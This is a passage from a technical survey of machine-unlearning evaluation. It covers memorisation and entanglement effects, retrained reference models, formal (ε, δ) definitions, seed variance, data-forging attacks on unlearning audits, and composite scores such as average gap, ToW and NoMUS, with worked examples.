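Their detailed results support this only in part. On the high-entanglement set from CIFAR-10, random labels cut retain accuracy to 92%, but SalUn kept it at 99.97%, higher than on the low-entanglement set. SalUn lost most of its score by over-forgetting, with a forget accuracy of 41%, against 77% for the retrained model. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18 network, however, SalUn's retain accuracy fell from almost 100% to 82% as entanglement rose.

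Over-forgetting also explains the relabelling methods' odd results on memorisation. These methods lower forget accuracy whether or not it should fall, which helps when the target is 23% and hurts when it is almost 100%. On the least memorised images, SalUn's forget accuracy was 81%, and a membership inference attack classed 96% of them as unseen, compared with 1% for the retrained model, a difference an attacker could easily notice.

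Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out how the damage spreads in simplified models. They first considered gradient ascent on a single example in linear regression. The extra squared error on a retained example, compared with retraining, is approximately

⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ²

where x_f is the forgotten example, x_q the retained one and σ² the noise in the data, and c does not depend on x_q. The term ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ measures how far the two examples point in the same direction. An example half as aligned with the forgotten one suffers a quarter of the damage, and one at right angles to it suffers none. When they deleted the digit 9 from a model of handwritten digits, the digits that the model represented as most similar to 9 lost the most accuracy.

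They also analysed random labelling with simultaneous training on the whole retain set. In their simplified model, this eventually restores agreement with the retrained model on every retained example, but not on new inputs that resemble the forget set. So a method can have retain accuracy near 100%, as SalUn does, and still damage predictions on those unseen inputs. To reduce this damage, they replace the random labels with predictions from a small "teacher" network trained only on the retained images nearest to the forget set. In a CIFAR-100 test of forgetting part of a class, this brought the unlearned model much closer to the retrained one.

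Zhao and colleagues tested entanglement by changing the forget set, so other differences between the sets could have affected the outcome. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and methods fixed and changed the model. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia and then used unlearning to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. For a share of training that ranged from none to all across the models, biology articles could update only a small reserved group of weights, which separated biology from other subjects inside the model. The entanglement score and two other measures confirmed that the separation grew as this share increased.

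They then compared the models at the same increase in loss on biology. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient difference, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on the retained articles as the most entangled one. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the difference was only a factor of 1.3 and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than entanglement, but this is still the best evidence so far that entanglement itself makes the trade-off worse.

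### Splitting the forget set

If the best method depends on how well the model has memorised an example, a mixed forget set may need several methods. Zhao and colleagues call their way of doing this the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm, or RUM:

1. Split the forget set into groups with similar memorisation scores.
2. Choose an unlearning method for each group, which may be to do nothing.
3. Unlearn the groups one after another, treating those still waiting as part of the retain set.

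The test used 3,000 images: the 1,000 with the lowest memorisation scores, the 1,000 nearest to 0.5 and the 1,000 with the highest. On CIFAR-10, unlearning the three groups in turn raised the tug-of-war score from 0.73 to 0.89 for SalUn and from 0.85 to 0.94 for fine-tuning. With three random groups instead, SalUn scored 0.73 and fine-tuning 0.71, so the gain came from grouping images with similar memorisation scores, not from working in smaller batches. The best combination, which scored 0.97, left the least memorised group alone, used fine-tuning for the middle group and used SalUn for the most memorised. On CIFAR-100, gradient difference was the best choice for all three groups, and splitting the images raised its score from 0.86 to 0.92.

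The order of the steps explains part of SalUn's gain. SalUn over-forgot the least memorised images in the first step, but later steps raised their accuracy again, presumably because the rest of the training data supports the same answers.

These scores are probably higher than a user would get. At every step, the researchers adjusted the settings until the model's accuracy was close to that of a retrained model, which a user would not have. The forget set was also unusual, because most images in datasets like CIFAR-10 have low memorisation scores and a random request would contain few with medium or high scores.

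The amount of computation required is a more basic problem, because calculating the memorisation scores requires training a great many models with different examples left out. The timings in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) imply that the scores take about 950 times as much computation as one retraining on CIFAR-10, and more than 3,000 times as much on CIFAR-100. A developer could reuse the scores for later requests, but would need a very large number of requests before this took less computation than retraining each time.

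They therefore looked for substitutes. One is the model's average confidence in the correct label over the course of ordinary training, since models tend to learn typical images early and unusual ones late. Its rank correlation with the memorisation score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and computing it took 17% and 8% of the time needed for retraining. But it has to be recorded during training. For a finished model, they suggest training it briefly on the test set and measuring how much its prediction for each image changes. This takes even less time but follows the memorisation score less closely, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.62.

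RUM worked about as well with the substitutes as with the true scores. With gradient difference on CIFAR-100, it scored between 0.89 and 0.97, depending on the substitute, against 0.92 with the true scores. The comparison is loose because each substitute also determined which 3,000 images were in the forget set. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) has since used the same kinds of substitute with a newer type of image model, for which the true scores take especially large amounts of computation.

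Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, extend the idea of doing nothing. They estimate each example's influence on the model and drop the least influential examples before unlearning starts. Dropping them from both the forget and retain sets cut the running time of three leading methods from the NeurIPS competition by up to about half, with little change in accuracy. When the task was to forget a whole class and only the forget set shrank, running time fell by 14%. The memorisation score ignores confidence, so a skipped example could in principle still leave a trace an attacker could find. Kleiman and colleagues checked this with several membership inference attacks and concluded that skipping the examples did not weaken privacy. People who have asked for their photographs to be removed may still object if a company decides to skip them.

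### Measuring by group and by neighbour

An average over the whole forget set can hide the examples that matter most. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals or phones, train a shared model without pooling their data. In the paper's experiments, one of ten clients asks for its data to be forgotten.

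Wei and colleagues' Grouped Memorization Evaluation first gives each of that client's examples a memorisation score. Feldman's score is calculated by leaving out one example at a time, so ten nearly identical photographs can each score close to zero because the other nine remain. Wei and colleagues instead leave out the client's whole dataset and average over several retrained models. They then sort the examples by score, divide them into the top 5%, the next three groups of 5% and the remaining 80%, and calculate the accuracy gap in each group.

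On CIFAR-100, with a different mix of classes at each client, the retrained model classified 61.3% of the forget set correctly. An existing method, FedOSD, nearly matched it at 61.5%, but in the most memorised group FedOSD scored 56% and the retrained model 22%. FedOSD was more accurate than the retrained model on the four most memorised groups and slightly less accurate than it on the rest, so the errors largely cancelled out. Wei and colleagues' own method was farther from the retrained model on the whole forget set (0.9 points, against 0.2 for FedOSD) but much closer in the most memorised group (5.5 points, against 34).

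The grouping needs several retrained models, so it suits research on unlearning methods better than checks on a single deletion request. Examples also enter the top group partly because the retrained models misclassify them, so some of the very low accuracy in that group may be due to chance.

Retain accuracy can hide damage in a similar way. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, separately tested the retained images most at risk. For each of 5,000 forgotten CIFAR-10 images, they found the retained image of the same class with the most similar embedding. After removing duplicates, they compared the unlearned and retrained models on the remaining 4,575 images.

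Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues also changed how an unlearning method chooses which weights to alter. Earlier methods picked the weights most important to the forget set, even if they also mattered to the retain set. The new method calculates each weight's importance to both sets and favours those that matter mainly to the forget set. It resets up to 30% of the weights to random values and retrains only those on the retain set. In eleven experimental settings, this reduced the damage to similar images. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) instead uses two stages. The first unlearns the forget set while protecting the less related retained examples, and the second restores accuracy on the closely related ones.

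### Whether memorised data is easier to forget

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) conclude that "the more you memorize, the easier you forget," which seems to be the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' conclusion. Chang and Khanna's analysis starts from a trained model at a minimum of the loss. Gradient difference updates the model to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. If small movements away from the minimum die out, the model stays there and unlearning fails. If they grow, the model escapes, which Chang and Khanna count as success.

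Whether the model escapes depends on coherence, the degree to which the loss curves in the same directions for different examples. When the forget and retain sets are highly coherent, their pushes on the model largely cancel and it stays where it is.

To connect this to memorisation, they analyse a small network trained on examples that each contain a signal shared by the whole class and some random noise. If the signal is weak, the network can fit its training data only by memorising the noise. The noise in one example has almost nothing in common with the noise in another, so coherence is low and the model escapes more easily. The mathematical support for this step is modest, because the theorem gives upper limits on two quantities whose ratio is the coherence, and the ratio of those limits changes by at most a factor of two between very noisy and very clean data.

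The experimental results are consistent with this, but they vary widely. Chang and Khanna added noise to CIFAR-10 images, trained a ResNet-18 on them and then tried to unlearn a tenth of the data. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 (standard deviation 2.3) with the least noise and 5.6 (standard deviation 1.8) with the most.

Zhao and colleagues rank the examples within one dataset by Feldman's score and measure how close the unlearned model comes to a retrained one. Chang and Khanna instead vary the noise in a whole dataset and measure how quickly the loss on the forget set rises, without comparing the result to a retrained model. A rising loss shows that the model has left its old solution, but it could be approaching the retrained model's behaviour or collapsing.

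Zhao and colleagues' figures fit both conclusions. After fine-tuning, forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 99% for the least memorised images and 46% for the most memorised. Gradient difference gave 98% and 48%. Memorised answers were thus much easier to change. They were also harder to unlearn properly, because their target was 23% and both methods left accuracy far above it. *Re-understanding Graph Unlearning through Memorization* (2026) likewise finds that highly memorised data is the hardest to unlearn in networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

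Chang and Khanna argue that random labels should weaken the link between the forget and retain sets, because the changes they cause are close to random noise. Dolgova and Stich derive the opposite, that the effect of wrong labels carries over to similar examples, and the image experiments mostly support this result. On the least memorised CIFAR-10 images, random labels cut retain accuracy to 91%, while gradient difference left it at 99.9%.

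## The reference model and what can stand in for it

A reference model provides a measurable target for a score such as forget accuracy. On the most memorised CIFAR-10 images, gradient difference left forget accuracy at 48%, and we can tell that it removed too little only because the retrained model scored 23%. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely for language models, extends this comparison to abilities. If the unlearned model has an ability that the reference model lacks, some influence of the forget set remains, but unlearning should preserve any ability that the reference model also has.

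### The formal definition

An accuracy gap compares two models on one measurement. The formal definition used by Triantafillou and colleagues covers every possible measurement. It draws on differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how much a computation's result may depend on one person's data. Let A be the training procedure and U the unlearning method. Then A(R) is a retrained model, and U(A(D), S, D) is what the method produces from the original model, the forget set and the full training set. The method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set M of possible models:

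Pr[A(R) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ M] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ M] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in training and unlearning, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Either procedure may be at most e^ε times as likely as the other to produce a model in M, plus a small allowance δ.

Suppose M contains every model that is more than 90% confident about one forgotten photograph, and retraining produces such a model in 10% of runs. With e^ε = 2 and δ = 0.01, unlearning must produce a model in M in between 4.5% and 21% of runs. The lower limit guards against over-forgetting, and the upper limit guards against leftover confidence.

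If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. For neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain all or part of the model. Researchers can rarely derive ε and δ theoretically for approximate methods, so they estimate ε from the models' outputs. This version of the definition fixes the training set and the forget set, so a small ε for one deletion request does not guarantee a small ε for the next.

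### Variation between training runs

A single retrained model is one draw from a distribution. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) therefore repeats the retraining and measures how much the resulting models differ. If two retrained models differ by half a point of accuracy, a gap of 0.3 points between an unlearned model and one of them is within the variation from retraining alone. Changing the training settings can also shift the whole distribution, which Kurmanji and colleagues cite as a reason not to penalise a method for failing to match one particular retrained model.

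The original model is usually a larger source of error. Many papers train one original model and run the unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, instead trained 75 original image classifiers from different random seeds and ran each method ten times on every one. If an experimenter trains I original models and unlearns each one J times, the variance of the average result is:

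(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

Here σ²_train is the variance due to the original model and σ²_unlearn is the variance between unlearning runs on the same model. Raising J reduces only the contribution of σ²_unlearn. For UNSIR, one of the methods tested, σ²_train for forget accuracy averaged 38.6 and σ²_unlearn averaged 22.9 when the task was to forget a whole class. Ten unlearning runs on one original model would therefore give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while one run on each of ten original models would give 2.5.

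Deterministic methods are the most misleading when tested on a single original model, because repeated runs show no variation. A corrected version of selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, gives the same result every time it runs on the same model, but its forget accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points across original models. With random labels, most of the variation came from the unlearning runs when the task was to forget part of a class. The retrained models typically varied less than the unlearned ones did across original models, so using a single reference is a smaller mistake than using a single original model. Repeating the training is also practical for small language models. Fine-tuning a one-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU took Lanyon and colleagues about ten minutes.

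Language models train in stages, and the order of those stages is another source of variation. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned the dataset that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. Gradient ascent on an eight-billion-parameter Llama lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics also varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

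They proved a related result for linear regression. Let Δ₀ be the difference in weights between two models trained on the same data in different orders. After t steps of gradient ascent, the difference is:

Δₜ = (I + (2η/k)XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀

In this formula, I is the identity matrix, X holds the k forget examples and η is the step size. Each step multiplies the difference by a factor greater than one in the directions that the forget examples cover. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially and cannot both stay close to the same retrained model. Giving each model its own reference, retrained in the matching order, would not help for long, because the distance between the two references is fixed while the unlearned models keep moving apart.

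The proof covers gradient ascent, and the experiments cover methods that use only the forget set's gradients, including basic NPO. Neither covers methods that also train on the retain set, such as gradient difference and SCRUB. Yu and colleagues conclude that retraining is an ill-posed target for methods that use only the forget set, but this is as much a reason to doubt those methods as to doubt the target.

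### The retain-only model

Nobody retrains a large language model from scratch to test an unlearning method. Researchers instead add the knowledge themselves, so that they can also leave it out. *FAME* (2025), a benchmark of invented actors described in several languages, follows the usual procedure:

1. Take a pretrained model that does not know the material.
2. Fine-tune one copy on the forget and retain sets together. This is the original model.
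3. Fine-tune another copy on the retain set alone. This is the retain-only model, which *FAME* calls the "Gold" model.
4. Apply the unlearning method to the original model.
5. Give the unlearned and retain-only models the same tests and compare the results.

It is easy to find a pretrained model that doesn't already know the material to be forgotten when that material is about invented people, since no pretraining text describes them. The search usually fails with the Harry Potter novels, because a pretrained model has probably learned a good deal about them already. Both fine-tuned copies inherit that knowledge, so the retain-only model shows only what a model would be like without the extra fine-tuning on the novels.

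Some scores can't be computed without a reference model. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) points out that TOFU's "truth ratio", which needs a model trained without the forget set, applies only to models fine-tuned on TOFU's fictional authors. A reference model can also expose misleading scores. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared models' whole output distributions with those of a retain-only model and found that unlearning can improve the usual scores while moving a model further from the reference.

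### Knowledge from pretraining

Real deletion requests may concern knowledge a model learned in pretraining. *PULSE* (2025) objects that TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, test only fine-tuned knowledge, which may be much easier or harder to remove than pretrained knowledge. Its own test tries to make a pretrained model unlearn celebrities about whom it already answers questions well. This establishes what the model knew at the start, but not what it would have known without the relevant pages, because no model trained without them exists.

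*Position* suggests three stand-ins and asks evaluators to state what each one fails to approximate. One is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the data entered training. But it also lacks everything the model learned later, so its lower score on a topic may only reflect less training. Another is a smaller model, trained once with the data and once without, though it may memorise less than the large model. An evaluator can also repeat, without the data, only the training stage that used it, which works if earlier stages did not contain the data.

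Other evaluators replace the missing model with unseen data. Kurmanji and colleagues do this to choose which version of a model to keep after running SCRUB. They collect new examples of the same kind as the forget set, so if the forgotten images all belong to one class, the new ones do too. They run SCRUB to the end, saving the model after every pass through the data, and measure the final model's error on the new examples. They then keep the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. They reason that a model can classify new examples correctly only by using general knowledge, which a retrained model would also have.

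This works only if the new examples resemble the forgotten ones. If the forgotten examples are the most memorised CIFAR-10 images, for instance, new images drawn at random from the same classes would set the target far too high, because a retrained model gets far fewer of the memorised images right than of ordinary unseen ones.

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses unseen data during unlearning itself. It averages the original model's predictions on unseen images and trains the model to treat forgotten images similarly. The original model still carries the forget set's influence, but the method assumes that this influence largely averages out on images the model never saw.

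Outsiders often cannot see a deployed language model's training data, so *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) collects a pool of text and divides it into two parts that stand in for the retain set and the test set. It requires the loss on the stand-in retain set to stay within a fixed distance of the original model's loss. The original model is a sensible reference for knowledge that should survive, but it gives no target for how much the model should forget.

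### Facts that the retain set also contains

A correctly retrained model may still answer questions about the forget set, because the retain set can contain the same facts. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai et al., 2026) measured this overlap in MUSE with a tool called LUCID, which converts both sets into short statements such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School) and removes every forget-set statement that also occurs in the retain set. It removed 32% of the 24,763 statements from the news articles to be forgotten, and 34% of the 41,123 from the books. A language model then writes roughly four questions for each remaining statement.

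The overlap made unlearning look less complete than it was. Task vectors, one of the methods tested on the news articles, trains a model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. When the test included the overlapping facts, the unlearned model gave answers containing every word of the correct answer to 18,166 of 126,224 questions (14%). Without those facts, it did so for 4,853 of 69,609 (7%). The other three methods showed a similar drop. MUSE's own questions have the same weakness. They touched on 2,922 of the facts extracted from the books, and 84% of these also occurred in the retain set.

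LUCID's figures are approximate. When Jiang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the extracted statements were accurate 76% of the time for news and 61% for books. The tool also looks for exact matches, so it misses facts that the retain set expresses differently, and it can treat two statements as the same when their contexts give them different meanings. Even when a fact is in the retain set, a model might not learn it from there. Questioning a model trained only on the retain set can settle this directly, and would also reveal knowledge that comparing texts cannot find. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that training on retain data alone may teach a model something about a forget set it has never seen.

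Overlap is therefore a reason to score against a reference model rather than a target of zero. Removing a fact wherever it came from requires a larger forget set that includes every text from which the model could learn it.

### Purposes that need other targets

Sometimes a developer wants the model to do worse on the forgotten data than a retrained model would. For removing harmful biases, for example, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible forget error. They use a different target when a model has learned from wrong labels, which is that it no longer confuses the classes involved.

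*Position* does not discuss hazardous knowledge, but its reasoning about biases applies there too. A model retrained without a collection of virology papers might still work out a dangerous answer from ordinary textbooks. A developer worried about biological weapons would not want an unlearned model to give that answer, even if the retrained model gives it too. *Position* would not count suppressing the answer as unlearning. The disagreement is partly about the word "unlearning", but it affects the scoring, because any measure of distance from the retrained model would penalise the model this developer prefers. The developer needs a separate test of whether the model can still give dangerous help.

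In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning should aim to match a retrained model rather than produce a fixed response. For each prompt, they want the unlearned model to give each possible answer the same probability that a reference model, trained only on the retain set, would give it. By this standard, teaching a model to refuse is correct only if the reference model would refuse, and making all answers equally likely is correct only if the reference model gives them equal probability.

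Suppressing answers that the reference model would still give causes a minimum error. Suppose the reference model gives a group of answers a total probability of ρ, and an unlearning method forces that probability down to α or less, where α is smaller than ρ. The two distributions then differ by at least ρ − α in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of answers. If the reference model gives the group a probability of 30% because of the retained data, and the method limits it to 5%, the distance is at least 0.25, whatever happens to the other answers. Suppressing fewer answers avoids this error, but may leave paraphrases of the forgotten text untouched.

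Their alternative, EASE, tries to subtract only the forget set's contribution. If p_D and p_R are the probabilities that the original and reference models give to an answer y to a prompt q, then:

log p_R(y | q) = log p_D(y | q) − Δ(y, q)

The correction Δ is unknown without retraining, so EASE estimates it with two small assistant models. It trains the first on the forget set and the retained examples most similar to it, and the second on only those retained examples. During generation, EASE adjusts the original model's score for each possible next token by subtracting a multiple of the first assistant's score and adding a multiple of the second's. EASE had the best combined score in five of the six main TOFU settings. But it doesn't change the original model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the correction.

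### Forged training records

Changing the weights would not by itself prove that the data was gone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that training on two different datasets can lead to the same weights, so nobody can tell from the weights which one a company used. The paper compares training to building a Lego castle from blocks lent by friends. If one friend wants a block back, the builder can return an identical spare lent by another friend and leave the castle alone. A builder who paints well can disguise any spare as the block the friend wants.

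The equivalent of painting is to forge the training record. Each training step adjusts the weights using the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. A company could find every batch that contains a deleted example and replace it in the record with a similar batch that does not. If g(wₜ, Bₜ) denotes the weights after a step from wₜ on batch Bₜ, an auditor who repeats the step with the forged batch B′ₜ accepts it when

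‖wₜ₊₁ − g(wₜ, B′ₜ)‖ ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance for rounding errors. The company could then pass the audit without changing the model at all. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that a company has to show an auditor that it ran a suitable one.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replied by measuring the rounding errors. When a forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest ordinary error at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times at a third, coarser one. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 at the coarsest precision sometimes brought the error down to the ordinary level, but not reliably throughout training. A forger has to succeed at every step that used the example.

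The tolerance is still hard to choose. Repeating a step on the same graphics card gave errors of about 10⁻⁸ for one small network, but using a different card could raise them to 10⁻⁶, so an auditor who set the limit near 10⁻⁸ could reject an honest record. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues would allow no error, which is possible only with the original hardware and software.

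Their reply covers existing attacks, which reuse examples already in the training data. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) warns that a forger may be able to craft new ones. It also assumes that the auditor has the full training record, so it does not address the claim that weights alone prove nothing. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes the approach that Thudi and colleagues recommended. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known kinds of forgery.

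A researcher can still use a retrained model to test a method, because the researcher trains both models and knows what went into each. The formal definition also fixes the training procedure A, so a company cannot satisfy it by pointing to an unusual choice of batches that would have produced the same weights.

### Telling unlearned and retrained models apart

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing unlearning scores with a game like those cryptographers use to define secure encryption. An adversary chooses the training data, receives the original model and then picks the forget set. A challenger produces an unlearned model and a retrained one, called the mirror model, and presents them in random order. The unlearning method passes if no efficient adversary can identify the unlearned model noticeably more often than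 by guessing.

The tests covered four methods on CIFAR-10, with 128 trials for each forget-set size. The adversary used either a membership inference score or the difference between each model's outputs and the original model's on slightly altered forget-set images. It was right more than 60% of the time at every size, and always right when the forget set was a whole class. Unlearned models tended to stay much closer to the original model than retrained ones did. Many also had membership scores that were too low, because their designers had treated the lowest score as the best.

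Brimhall and colleagues also proved that no deterministic unlearning method can pass if training is random, because the adversary can run the method on the original model and check which of the two models matches the result. Differential privacy can make a method pass when the adversary sees only outputs, but the required settings leave the model no more useful than an untrained one.

These results assume a very powerful adversary, as the paper acknowledges. A real attacker may not have the original model, the full training set or the details of the method. The proof against deterministic methods fails if the attacker lacks the original model. The (ε, δ) definition does not rule out deterministic methods, because its probabilities include the randomness in training the original model.

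The game also counts any detectable difference as a failure, even one that reveals only that unlearning took place and nothing else about the forgotten examples. That fact can matter for privacy, since it may expose a deletion request, but it matters less to a developer who is correcting wrong labels. Because a method either passes or fails, the definition also cannot rank the many methods that fail. To rank them, an experimenter has to measure how far each one is from the reference model, as the adversary's tests already do.

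## Composite scores built from accuracy gaps

Results tables for unlearning usually have four or five columns, and one method seldom leads in all of them. A composite score reduces the columns to one number, so that a researcher can put the methods in order. Building one takes four steps:

1. Measure the unlearned model and the reference model in the same way on the same data.
2. Subtract the reference model's value from the unlearned model's, usually dropping the sign.
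3. Orient and scale the results, so that they all point the same way (higher is better, say) and cover a common range such as 0 to 1.
4. Combine them by a fixed rule, such as the mean or the product.

This looks mechanical, but a different choice at any step can reverse a ranking.

### The average gap

The simplest rule is the mean. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, used it to test whether unlearning works better on a pruned network, one whose smallest weights have been set to zero. They called the result the "disparity average". Fan and colleagues calculated the same quantity for SalUn and called it the average gap, which is the more common name. If m(θ, S) is the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack takes for unseen, then:

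average gap = ¼ · [ |a(θᵤ, S) − a(θᵣ, S)| + |a(θᵤ, R) − a(θᵣ, R)| + |a(θᵤ, T) − a(θᵣ, T)| + |m(θᵤ, S) − m(θᵣ, S)| ]

A perfect match scores zero, and lower is better. Both papers report running time in a separate column.

Equal weights do not give the four gaps equal influence. When Fan and colleagues compared nine methods on a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the membership gaps ranged from 1.5 to 24.5 points, but the retain gaps only from 0.1 to 2.3. The membership gap therefore largely determines the ranking. Sorting by that gap alone gives the same order as the average gap, except that one variant of SalUn moves from second place to fifth.

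Leaving out the membership gap reverses the ranking. With all four gaps, random labels have an average gap of 7.2 points and fine-tuning 3.8. Without the membership gap, the averages are 1.4 and 1.6, so random labels look slightly better. Two papers can therefore both report an "average gap" but rank the same methods differently because they averaged different gaps.

### The tug-of-war score

Zhao and colleagues devised the tug-of-war score (ToW) for their experiments on memorisation and entanglement. It turns each accuracy gap into a closeness, 1 minus the gap, and multiplies the three:

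ToW = (1 − |a(θᵤ, S) − a(θᵣ, S)|) · (1 − |a(θᵤ, R) − a(θᵣ, R)|) · (1 − |a(θᵤ, T) − a(θᵣ, T)|)

A variant, ToW-MIA, replaces the forget-accuracy gap with the membership gap:

ToW-MIA = (1 − |m(θᵤ, S) − m(θᵣ, S)|) · (1 − |a(θᵤ, R) − a(θᵣ, R)|) · (1 − |a(θᵤ, T) − a(θᵣ, T)|)

ToW and ToW-MIA can rank the same models in opposite orders. Using Fan and colleagues' averages for forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, random labeling scores 0.96 on ToW and fine-tuning scores 0.95, but on ToW-MIA random labeling scores 0.74 and fine-tuning scores 0.90. Only ToW-MIA reflects how unsure random labeling leaves the model about the forgotten images.

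Zhao and Triantafillou report both scores, ToW for accuracy and ToW-MIA for privacy. In one of their CIFAR-100 experiments, they split the forget set by the model's confidence during training and unlearned the parts in turn. This raised fine-tuning's ToW from 0.81 to 0.86, while its ToW-MIA went from 0.88 to 0.86. With only three runs each, the error ranges overlap in both comparisons, so the experiment does not clearly show that the accuracy benefit carried over to privacy.

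### NoMUS and the chance-level target

In *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*, Choi and Na (2023) proposed a score that doesn't need a retrained model, unlike the average gap and both versions of ToW. In their benchmarks, a model must forget particular people while its task stays the same. In MUFAC, the model sorts face photographs collected in South Korea into eight age groups. In MUCAC, it labels celebrities as male or female, old or young, and smiling or not.

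To measure forgetting, Choi and Na train a classifier to tell the forgotten people from people the model never saw, using only the model's loss on each photograph. If M is the classifier's accuracy, the normalised machine unlearning score (NoMUS) is:

NoMUS = λ · a(θᵤ, T) + (1 − λ) · (1 − 2|M − ½|)

The weight λ is normally ½. Because of the absolute value, an attack that is nearly always wrong counts as no better than one that is nearly always right. The factor of 2 scales the second term to range from 0 to 1.

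NoMUS replaces the reference values with two fixed ideals, an attack that does no better than chance and the highest possible test accuracy. A retrained model may therefore not score highest. On MUCAC, SCRUB scored 0.906, the untouched original model 0.886, and the retrained model 0.863. The original model scored higher than the retrained one because its test accuracy was 89%, compared with 81%, which outweighed the slightly more successful attack on it. On MUFAC, the retrained model scored higher than the original, as expected, at 0.699 compared with 0.584.

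Jung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Reset for Unlearning*, later used NoMUS to test a method that resets half of an image model's filters and then fine-tunes it on the retain set. On MUFAC, their method scored 0.790, compared with 0.745 for SCRUB and only 0.642 for the retrained model. They state that their ideal is a model on which the attack fails completely and whose test accuracy is at least that of a fine-tuned model, rather than the retrained model.

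This choice has some merit, because NoMUS does not inherit the faults of a bad reference model. The retrained model got 40% of the MUFAC test set right, compared with 59% for fine-tuning. The forget set was only 15% of the training data, so the shortfall probably has more to do with how the model was retrained than with the missing faces. ToW would use the 40% as its target and penalize any model that did better.

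But chance is the right target only if the unseen people resemble the forgotten ones. If the forget set consists of unusual photographs, an attack can tell the two groups apart even on a perfectly retrained model, and a method can lower M to ½ only by leaving some memorisation in place. Choi and Na's attack was correct about 54% of the time on the retrained model for both benchmarks, so the mismatch between the two groups was small.

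Because the ideals are fixed, a useless model can also score well. Suppose a model gives all eight MUFAC age groups the same probability for every photograph. Its loss never varies, so the attack does no better than chance, and the second half of the score is perfect. If the age groups are equally common, test accuracy is one in eight and NoMUS is 0.56, only just below the original model's 0.584. With two-way labels like MUCAC's, a model of this kind scores 0.75. Gradient ascent came close to this in practice, scoring 0.67 on MUCAC even though its test accuracy was 42%, which is worse than chance.

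### A worked example

Suppose a reference model has a forget accuracy of 0.86, a retain accuracy of 0.99 and a test accuracy of 0.85. Model A is the original model with no unlearning applied. Models B, C and D come from three unlearning methods. To compare the average gap with ToW on equal terms, the table uses only the three accuracy gaps and leaves out membership inference.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap | ToW |
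|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| A (do nothing) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.047 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.017 | 0.95 |

For D, the gaps are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.017, and ToW is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.95.

Both composite scores rank D first because it is close to the reference on every metric. Ranking by lowest forget accuracy would instead put B first, then C, then D, even though B has over-forgotten and falls 45 points below the target.

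B has one large error and is otherwise perfect, while C is 17 points too low on all three sets. The average gap ranks B slightly above C, but ToW ranks C slightly above B. Which is better depends on what the model is for. B still works but may reveal which examples someone had removed, and C is a noticeably worse classifier.

### Comparison with doing nothing

A beats B and C on both scores, although no unlearning has been applied to it. Its retain accuracy equals the reference model's, its test accuracy is one point away, and its forget accuracy is only 13 points away. Any method that starts from A starts with a ToW of 0.86, so a published score of 0.80 would mean that unlearning had made the model worse.

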